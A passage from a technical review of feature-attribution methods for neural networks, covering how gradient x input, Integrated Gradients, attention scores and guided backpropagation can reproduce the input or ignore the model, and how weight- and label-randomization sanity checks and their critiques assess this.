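Brightening pixel 3 raises the output of model C and lowers that of model D. The signed scores show this difference, because every nonzero score has opposite signs in the two models. Displaying absolute values hides the difference and leaves only the input itself. Both models are most sensitive to pixel 1, but the product of gradient and input is zero there.

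The absolute scores here are proportional to the pixel values because each gradient has the same size at pixels 2 and 3. With a gradient of (2, −10, 1), the absolute scores would be (0, 10, 5), and the dark pixel would rank first. Multiplying by the input can therefore make the picture appear in the explanation, but how much of it appears depends on the gradient.

### How much of the picture survives

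For pixels that are not black, the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log|E_i|=\log|x_i|+\log|g_i|$$

Suppose that two models have gradients that are independent of each other and of the image, and equally variable. Across the pixels of one image, the correlation between the two models' log scores is then

$$\rho=\frac{\text{Var}(\log|x|)}{\text{Var}(\log|x|)+\text{Var}(\log|g|)}$$

If the gradient entries are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance, $\text{Var}(\log|g|)$ is $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23. An image whose log brightness has the same variance gives a correlation of 0.5, and a flatter image with a variance of 0.25 gives only 0.17. The signed scores have an expected correlation of zero for any image. Black pixels, which the formula leaves out, score zero for both models and make the maps look more alike, so a white digit on a black background is an especially bad case.

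Adebayo and colleagues tried this with ImageNet photographs. They multiplied a fixed image $x$ by two random vectors, $u$ and $v$, drawn from truncated normal or uniform distributions, and compared $x\odot u$ with $x\odot v$ as they increased the noise. The input dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that input-weighted methods could conceivably return mostly the input when the gradients look noisy. The experiment does not show that this happens in a trained network, whose gradient may be close to zero over the whole background. In that case, even a bright background disappears from the product.

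### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x-x'$ instead of $x$. For a linear model $S(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the gradient is $w$ at every point on the path, so

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-x')\odot\int_0^1 w\,d\alpha=(x-x')\odot w$$

The version that Adebayo and colleagues print has an extra factor of one half, probably because of the notation, since differentiating $S(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ with respect to $x$ gives $\alpha w$ instead of $w$. If model C is linear, its scores with a black baseline are (0, −1, 5).

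A white baseline of (5, 5, 5) changes the scores to (−10, 4, 0). The bright pixel scores zero and the black pixel has the largest score in magnitude, so the map resembles a photographic negative. In any network, linear or not, a pixel equal to its baseline value scores zero.

Several other methods also multiply by the input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles every activation, so the gradient stays constant along the line from a black (all-zero) baseline to the input, and Integrated Gradients equals gradient × input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and LRP-ε, a close relative of LRP-z, are equivalent to backpropagation with a modified gradient. In the same networks, with a zero baseline, both also equal gradient × input. LRP-z and DeepLIFT avoided the rank-one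 convergence that Sixt and colleagues found, but they can still copy the input through this multiplication.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) argues that input-weighted methods fail randomization tests on images because the multiplier doesn't depend on the model's parameters. This is only part of the reason, since a shared multiplier makes two maps look alike only if it varies enough to outweigh their gradients.

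A method can also keep the multiplication and pass such tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes a gradient × input map for every label, compares the maps at each pixel, and removes pixels that are less relevant to the chosen label. The pixel value is the same for every label, so differences between the gradients determine which pixels are removed.

### Embedding length as the brightness of a token

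For text, the length of a token's embedding plays the role of brightness. Let $e$ be the embedding and $g$ the gradient of the chosen output with respect to it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that $g$ is random and isotropic, meaning that it is equally likely to point in any direction, and that its typical size is the same for every token. If its entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

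$$g\cdot e\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\;\sigma^2\lVert e\rVert^2\right)$$

$$\mathbb E\,|g\cdot e|=\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma\,\lVert e\rVert\approx 0.80\,\sigma\,\lVert e\rVert$$

Under this assumption, the expected absolute score is proportional to the embedding's length and depends on nothing else about the token. Individual scores would still vary widely. If one embedding is five times as long as another and their gradients are independent, the shorter one gets the higher absolute score about 13% of the time. This rises to about 37% if the longer one is only one and a half times as long. The same derivation applies to Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, where $g$ is the average gradient along the path. It does not apply to the norm of the plain gradient, which does not contain $e$.

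Some researchers also discard the sign. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and takes the $L_2$ norm of the result. For the embedding (2, 1) and gradient (3, −4) from the earlier example, the product is (6, −4), so the norm is about 7.2, while the dot product is 2. The norm also tends to grow with the embedding's length, and it loses the signs that distinguished model C from model D. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) calls the dot product the natural choice when the user wants to know whether a token counted for or against a decision.

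Real gradients do not meet the equal-size assumption. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) recorded gradients for each token during training and found that their aggregate magnitude fell as token frequency rose. Rare tokens also tend to have longer embeddings, according to earlier work cited in *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024). Both effects would raise the gradient × input scores of rare words. But the recorded gradients were of the training loss, and those of a finished model's logits may behave differently.

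Abbasi and colleagues also ranked tokens by embedding length alone, ignoring context and the chosen output. On Llama 2, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, removing the tokens with the longest embeddings lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.299 on average, compared with 0.236 for gradient × input and 0.256 for a random order. On DeBERTa, a smaller model, gradient × input did better than length (0.565 against 0.473) at a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The results differ, so gradient × input scores are not just embedding lengths. The comparison gives a reason to include length as a baseline, but it does not measure how strongly length affects the scores.

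Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured preferences for positions and tokens more directly. They trained two classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on 20-token sequences with random labels, so that no position or token could help predict the label. Then they recorded which token each method scored highest in each test sequence and measured how far these choices were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. The position figures below come from random strings of full stops and commas, and the token figures from shuffled strings of different punctuation marks:

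| | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients without the multiplication | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients with the multiplication | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Multiplying by the embedding reduced both kinds of bias for the plain gradient and increased both for the path-averaged gradient. Embedding length is therefore not the only source of these biases. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token.

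Some of this bias may come from the classifiers, since a pre-trained model can be more sensitive to certain positions even when they carry no information about the label. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so at least some of the methods must add bias. Kamp and colleagues also trained the classifiers to detect causal statements in three-sentence texts, with the sentences arranged in all six possible orders. Both classifiers learned the task almost perfectly, and for BERT the top-scoring token was somewhat more often in the last sentence. Neither experiment used a model that generates text.

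### Attention weights have no chosen output

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute attention weights as they read. The weights determine how much information each position takes from the others, and people often display them as token scores. Huang and Chan give the standard formula:

$$\lambda_i=\text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The query $q$ comes from the position that is gathering information, the key $k_i$ comes from the token it may draw on, and $d$ is the dimension of these vectors. The formula doesn't include the model's output. The model computes one set of attention weights and uses the result to compute the logits of all possible next tokens, so the attention scores for "yes" and "no" are identical.

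For example, suppose a single attention layer reads two tokens whose value vectors (the information they pass on) are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer outputs (0.7, 0.3). If the first entry is the logit of "yes" and the second is the logit of "no", then the first token provides all the support for "yes" and the second provides all the support for "no". But the attention weights are 0.7 and 0.3 for both answers.

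Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced to follow information through many layers, has the same limitation. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A_l$ with the identity matrix, to account for the part of each vector that bypasses attention, and multiplies the results:

$$R=\tilde A_L\cdots\tilde A_2\tilde A_1,\qquad \tilde A_l=\tfrac12(A_l+I)$$

Rollout still leaves out the output. It can also favor early positions, because in a model that generates text each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the second divides its attention equally between them at every layer. After $L$ layers, rollout attributes $0.75^L$ of the second token's final representation to that token itself. After 12 layers this is about 3%, and the other 97% goes to the first token, whatever the words are. The $z^+$ rule shows the same kind of convergence,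 since both methods multiply non-negative matrices.

These methods are class-insensitive by construction, but they do not reconstruct the input in the sense of $E(x,M,o)\approx g(x)$. Queries and keys depend on the model's weights, so attention scores can change when the model does. They may suit questions about where a layer gathers information. Comparing two answers requires more than attention scores, and Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM adds the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the attention layer's output. In the two-token example, this would give scores of (0.7, 0) for "yes" and (0, 0.3) for "no". When answers have several tokens, attention can differ once the model has read the first token of each answer, but those attention scores still do not show which input tokens favoured one answer at the point where the two diverged.

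### Identical predictions with different gradients

The plain gradient does take a chosen output, and it contains no multiplication by the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that it can nevertheless be unrelated to a classifier's predictions. For logits $f_i$, the softmax probabilities are

$$p_i(x)=\frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_j\exp f_j(x)}$$

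Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $\exp h(x)$, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla h(x)$. Suppose a classifier with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ has the logits $x_1$ and 0. The gradient of the first logit is (1, 0). Adding $10x_2$ to both logits changes it to (1, 10), so the second input seems ten times as important as the first, although it has no effect on either probability.

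If the function added to every logit is $h(x)=\frac c2\lVert x\rVert^2$, each logit's gradient gains the term $c\,x$, and for a large enough $c$ every class's gradient map is nearly a copy of the image. The result assumes only that the classifier ends in a softmax and that the added function is differentiable. It shows that such networks can exist, but it does not show that ordinary training produces them.

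Explaining the difference between two logits solves this problem because $h$ cancels. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applies six attribution methods to language models in this contrastive way. Log-probabilities are also unaffected by $h$. The original gradient correctly described the slope of the logit, but it would be a mistake to treat one logit as the prediction.

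Srinivas and Fleuret make a separate argument against gradients of the loss. Adding $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. This construction is less damaging than the softmax one because the ripple does change the function slightly, and the gradient correctly reflects that change. It shows that the slope at a single point may be a poor guide to larger changes.

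If logit gradients can be almost anything, there has to be some other reason why they often outline the object in a photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that the logits contain an implicit model of the data. If $\exp f_i(x)$ is proportional to the probability of seeing image $x$ together with class $i$, then

$$\nabla_x f_i(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=i)$$

The gradient then points towards images that are more typical of the class. They hypothesized that gradients look structured to the extent that this implicit model matches the real distribution of images.

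To test it, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that improved the match (score matching), another had a term that worsened it, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They generated images by following each network's gradient uphill and used a separate classifier to identify them. The classifier correctly identified 72.75% of the images from the score-matched network, 16.40% from the one with the worsened match, and 59.47% from the standard network. The network with the gradient penalty scored highest, at 80.07%, although the penalty was not designed to model the data.

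In another test, they removed the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured the loss of accuracy. To compare the maps fairly, they chose pixels using the gradients of each of the four networks but always measured accuracy on the same standard network. That network lost less accuracy when the pixels were chosen using the gradients of the score-matched or gradient-penalised network than when they were chosen using its own. This fits the idea that gradients reflect what is typical in the data. But the gradient penalty may also have produced less noisy maps of features that all four networks share, so the experiment does not show that the implicit model is the cause.

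Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers, but they leave open why standard training would match the implicit model to the data. Even if they are right, the failure they describe is different from input reconstruction. The network learns the implicit model during training, so a logit gradient can depend strongly on the network and still reveal little about how the network chooses between classes.

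### Equal scores for models that behave differently

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that methods that satisfy completeness and are linear can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. A method is linear, roughly, if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

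For example, the one-input models $f_A(x)=x$ and $f_B(x)=4x-3x^2$ both output 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at the input $x=1$, so completeness forces the score to be 1 for both. But the slope at $x=1$ is 1 for $f_A$ and −2 for $f_B$, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f_A$ and lowers the output of $f_B$.

Suppose a user sees only the score and has to say whether a small increase in the input would raise the output. The user has the same information about both models, so if they answer correctly for $f_A$ with probability $p$, they answer correctly for $f_B$ with probability $1-p$. Averaged over the two models, the user does no better than a coin toss. The same problem arises in models with many inputs, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP are linear and score each part of a sum such as $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$ separately.

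The argument requires a moderately rich class of models, which neural networks easily provide. If a user knew the model was linear, for example, they could divide the score by $x-x'$ and recover the slope. The baseline must also lie outside the small region the question is about. If it were very close to the input, the score would be a good estimate of the local slope.

The theorems are narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of the result, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. They do not cover the plain gradient, which gives the correct answer about a small increase for both models, though it may be wrong about a larger one. Integrated Gradients also still correctly shows that each output is 1 higher than at the baseline. The result is a worst case, so it does not show how often a trained network behaves like $f_B$. It does matter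 for two common uses of attribution: finding features that a model relies on by mistake, and telling people how to change an input, such as a loan application, to get a different decision.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. At $x=1.1$, $f_A$ outputs 1.1 and $f_B$ outputs 0.77, which answers the question in this example. A model with thousands of interacting inputs can require many evaluations, but each one measures the behaviour that the user asked about.

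Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) later proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry the same information. They checked the work with the proof assistant Lean. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in all the data, the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ make the same predictions, and retraining may produce either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model can therefore reverse between training runs. Caraker and colleagues resolve this by averaging SHAP scores over several trained models, but a developer who has deployed one of those models may still need to know which feature it uses.

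## Image classifiers with randomized weights or labels

Most of the proofs do not cover ordinary trained classifiers, so Adebayo and colleagues tested these classifiers experimentally. They changed what a network had learned, kept the image the same, and measured how much the attribution map changed. Researchers now commonly use their two tests to check new methods, but there are serious objections to the tests, and a software bug distorted one of the original results.

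### Replacing the weights

In the first test, the experimenter computes the map for one image and one class using a trained network. The experimenter then replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the class logits, with random numbers and computes the map again. This is repeated layer by layer down the network until no learned weights remain. A variant randomizes only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, to show which layers the map depends on.

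Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

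They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each map's pixels by score and compares the rankings, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth correlates the two maps' histograms of edge directions (HOG). As a baseline for no similarity, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

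The plain gradient map changed with the weights. On Inception v3, its signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The signed rank correlations for Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients fell just as fast, but their rank correlations of absolute values, SSIM and HOG similarity all stayed high. In the maps of a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after the weights in several blocks had been randomized, so a viewer could not have told from the maps that the network could no longer classify anything.

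Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of regions. It weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by how strongly the class logit responds to it, sums the weighted maps and drops negative values. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed, because its maps changed visibly. By SSIM, however, it clustered with the methods that failed, so the verdict depends on the measure.

They reported no change in the maps from guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, whichever layers they randomized. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by Grad-CAM's. The bug affected both methods.

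### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. The network could do this only by memorizing the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. A map that is the same for both networks cannot explain how the images relate to their true labels.

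The maps from the plain gradient and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, changed substantially. Grad-CAM's regions became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, many scores changed sign, but the digit stayed clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

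The visible digit seems to come from the final multiplication by the input. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* repeated the shuffled-label test on MNIST using Integrated Gradients with and without that step. Without it, the maps looked random and showed almost no trace of the digit.

### Edges with and without a model

An edge detector fails both tests because it uses neither the model's weights nor the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with saliency maps from Inception v3. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled the edge detector's output most. The researchers also blanked out everything in an image except its edges and computed the maps again. The new maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much like those for the whole image.

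This resemblance is weaker evidence than the randomization tests. A network that did recognise objects by their outlines would also deserve a map of outlines. Edges can even appear in the plain gradient, as Adebayo and colleagues showed with a network that has a single 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU at every position and an output $l(x)$ that adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it is not. Away from the borders, the gradient is

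$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

The image affects the gradient only by determining which of the nine nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there, but the pattern can change at an edge.

A strip of pixels is enough to show this. Each unit adds its own pixel to the one on its left and subtracts the one on its right. The strip continues beyond the table with the same brightness on either side.

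| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Value entering the ReLU | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient of the output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the unit at pixel 3 is inactive, and the gradient differs from 1 only near the edge. If the filter is reversed, so that each unit adds the pixel to its right and subtracts the one to its left, every unit is active and the gradient is 1 everywhere, so the map no longer shows the edge. The gradient is correct in both cases, because it gives the true effect of brightening each pixel. So a map that shows edges is not necessarily a reconstruction of the input. But many different filters will switch units on or off at the same edges, so correct gradient maps of different convolutional networks can look alike.

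### The bug and what survives it

Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight randomization test and got different maps for guided backpropagation than Adebayo and colleagues had. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were randomized. The published claim that these maps never change is therefore wrong.

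The claim that some attribution methods ignore a network's last layers still holds. Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16 from the last layer to the first and used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare the resulting attribution maps with the originals. For one group of methods, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers had been randomized, while the other group's maps changed. The methods split the same way on ResNet-50, and also when the maps were compared with those for a randomly chosen class. In that comparison, the second group's SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

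More methods failed than Adebayo and colleagues had reported. The additional ones included DeconvNet, RectGrad and the methods whose relevance signals had converged. Of the methods that alter the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. For some failing methods, randomizing the last layer flipped the sign of the entire map. Sixt and colleagues did not count this as a real change, so they compared each new map with both the original and its negative and kept the higher SSIM.

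The corrected result also agrees better with the proofs about random and partly trained networks, in which the convolutional filters shape the guided backpropagation map and the later layers barely affect it. Adebayo and colleagues also showed virtually indistinguishable guided backpropagation maps of an X-ray from a network trained to estimate children's bone age and from the same network with entirely random weights. This example needs more caution because Sixt and colleagues did not say whether the bug had affected it, and the proofs suggest the maps should differ somewhat, since a random network should return more of the image.

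### Absolute values and black pixels

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), had reported that random and trained networks give explanations that look similar and have high rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected in a reply, *A Note about*. They traced the high correlation for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis.

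One choice was to take the absolute values of the attribution scores. Sundararajan and Taly computed maps for 50 MNIST digits while randomizing a small convolutional network from the top layer down. With signed scores, the rank correlation between the original and randomized maps fell to zero.

The other choice was to include the black background. Black pixels always score zero with a black baseline, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These pixels share the lowest rank in both maps once the scores are absolute. If a fraction $q$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, then in a large image the rank correlation is about

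$$\rho=\frac{3q}{3q+(1-q)^2}$$

This is 0.86 for $q=0.5$ and 0.98 for $q=0.8$. Two unrelated networks would therefore give a correlation close to 1 on MNIST.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but kept the absolute values, the correlation dropped sharply and levelled off at about 0.4. To explain the remaining correlation, they multiplied the digits by pairs of random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424, so the shared factor $x-x'$ produces about that much similarity by itself.

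They also recommended showing positive and negative scores separately. Displayed this way, parts of the digit 8 switched from positive to negative as the weights changed, and the trained network's map highlighted whole strokes while the randomized networks' maps looked disjointed. The sum of the scores also approached zero as the weights were randomized, but ordinary displays hide this because software stretches each map to the full range of brightness.

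Adebayo and colleagues addressed these points in the full paper, which reports both signed and absolute correlations. They maintained that properties such as the sum of the scores would not affect how people perceive the pictures. The objection also does not cover their results on photographs, because they computed SSIM and HOG similarity from signed maps and the values for Integrated Gradients stayed high.

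Both sides are largely right. Integrated Gradients scores depend on the weights, so a program that uses the signed scores gets information about the network, but a person who looks at a picture of their absolute values may see mostly the input. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that more work was needed on how people read such maps, and did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

### Pictures with only one object

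Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of images can make a good method fail a randomization test. In their handwritten-digit example, similar maps may be correct for both networks. This is an extreme case, but many ImageNet photographs also contain a single centred object.

They put this in terms of causes. The task $T$ determines which images $X$ the experimenter uses and also what the trained network $M_t$ has learned. The task can therefore create a resemblance between the trained and random networks' maps that is not due to the attribution method. The standard remedy is to compare the models separately for each task and then average over the tasks in which the image could occur:

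$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map from the network trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ is the map from the random network. Adebayo and colleagues in effect included only natural tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks, chosen so that a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one does.

In the simplest task, half the MNIST images had their bottom half deleted, and a network was trained to tell which were incomplete. Given a complete digit, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and for a random one.

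In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the added shape, if any, and a second learned to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. These maps differed from those of a random network.

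The last task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One photograph came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five classes that did not affect it. A ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, reached about 77% accuracy after training on these pairs. The maps from both methods highlighted the espresso for this network, but they highlighted both photographs for a ResNet-18 with random weights and for one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs.

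These experiments show that guided backpropagation is more than an edge detector, since an edge detector would have outlined the baboon as well. The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but the differences are clear. The results also fit what Sixt and colleagues found, because each task had its own network with its own filters, and guided backpropagation does depend on the filters in the early layers. A network whose task doesn't depend on the digit can stop passing it on before the last layers. To test whether the maps also reflect the final decision, one would have to change only the last layers or the class being explained, and guided backpropagation fails both tests.

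The averaging formula is also limited because a method passes if its maps differ on one well-chosen task, even if they stay the same on the task a user cares about. Yona and Greenfeld accept a version of this point, concluding that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. They suggest comparing methods on specific tasks instead.

### Noise, preserved activations and occlusion

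Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). In each photograph, they replaced the 30 patches that an attribution method ranked highest, one after another, with the same patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the class's softmax score fell. The score fell much further for patches chosen by guided backpropagation and several kinds of relevance propagation than for those chosen by the plain gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. In the weight test, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three.

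They gave two explanations. The first concerns the similarity measure. For a small window in two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two windows, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the scores are noise, the covariance is about zero and only $C_2$ remains in the numerator. With variances of 0.04 and $C_2=0.0009$, a usual value for scores between 0 and 1, the factor is about 0.01. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps with non-negative covariance, zero covariance minimizes the expected SSIM. A method can therefore improve its result by adding noise to its maps. Gradients of deep ReLU networks already resemble noise, which helps them in a test where the lowest similarity wins.

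The second explanation is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to part of the image, such as the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore give the lake a score of zero in both cases. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer with five random seeds. In the relevance maps, the lake, grass and skin stayed unimportant every time, while outlines of faces, fingers and a golf ball stayed visible.

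Strong activations also tend to remain strong. For example, a unit in the next layer might use random weights to add up two groups with the same number of activations, where those in one group are five times as large as those in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only 6% of the time. A bright, busy region will therefore usually dominate a random network's output too, and the region's absolute scores will be high. This advantage shrinks when the weak group is larger, and with 25 times as many weak units as strong ones, that 6% rises to 25%.

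Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits still correlated strongly with their original values. Since the network's output changed little, a faithful map should change little too. This argument applies mainly to the variant that randomizes one layer at a time, because once the final layer is also random, the logits no longer correspond to their original classes.

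Some similarity is legitimate for these reasons, but they do not justify an SSIM close to 1. A random classifier on top of trained filters can still ignore the lake, but there is no reason to expect it to weigh the face against the golf ball as the trained classifier did. Binder and colleagues themselves say that the problem is worse with absolute scores than with signed ones.

The occlusion result needs a similar qualification. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and blurring it lowers the score of the correct class. A map can therefore do well on this test by locating the object, even if the map would be the same for every other class. Running an edge detector through the same procedure would show how much of guided backpropagation's lead comes from the picture alone. Guided backpropagation may well find the important region better than the gradient does and still be unable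 to show why the network scored one class higher than another.

Binder and colleagues argue that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but that researchers should not use it to rank the methods that pass.

### Repairs to the weight test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) try to remove these faults. They randomize from the bottom layer up, so that no trained filters remain beneath the random layers. Before comparing maps, they divide the scores by their root mean square, following Binder and colleagues, because normalizing each map by its lowest and highest scores lets a few extreme pixels set the scale.

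Their Smooth test reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomized networks. The gradient methods did worse on this test than before, while guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This narrowing confirms that noise had made the gradient methods look better. But roughly nine-tenths of the gap remained, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of it.

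Their Efficient test does not compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores spread over more bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after full randomization:

$$\hat q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat e$ is the random network's map. A positive value counts in the method's favour, on the reasoning that a random network's outputs are less orderly and a faithful map should reflect this.

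An edge detector scores exactly zero, as it should, but a correct explanation can also score zero. In the four-pixel example, model A's gradient was (2, 0, 1, 0) and model B's was (0, 2, 0, 1). The two maps highlight different pixels but contain the same numbers, so their entropies are equal. A reconstruction could also get a positive score if the random network returned a more detailed copy of the image than the trained one.

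Hedström and colleagues applied the Efficient test to ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on the small network LeNet with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in all of these settings, and none reached the entropy of purely random scores.

Later papers use several versions of the original test, which makes their results hard to compare. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as one diagnostic among others, citing the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers chosen at random and defines the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps, so a map whose scores all change sign counts as unchanged.

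### Vision transformers

Results from convolutional networks may not carry over to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks of both kinds, using measures of localization, robustness and faithfulness, and found that rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably predict rankings on transformers.

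The few randomization results on transformers are mixed. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) modified the architecture so that each class logit is a sum of contributions from individual patches, and used these contributions as the map. When they randomized the network from the top, the absolute rank correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 at the classification layer and then levelled off. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that randomizing ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, visibly changed the maps from Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method.

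In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a form of relevance propagation (LRP-αβ) adapted to ViT-B/16 still had a rank correlation of 0.454 and a HOG similarity of 0.469 with its original maps after the weights in every layer were randomized. Its rank correlation was the highest of all the methods tested on that network.

The paper also represents the backward pass as a set of routes from the output to the input, each with a probability, and measures the distance between the trained and random networks' probabilities. This distance rose at the first randomized layer and stayed near the value for a fully random network, although the maps remained partly similar. The weights therefore affect the calculation, but much of the difference disappears when the routes are added up into one score per pixel. The paper acknowledges that this helps locate the fault but does not correct the map.

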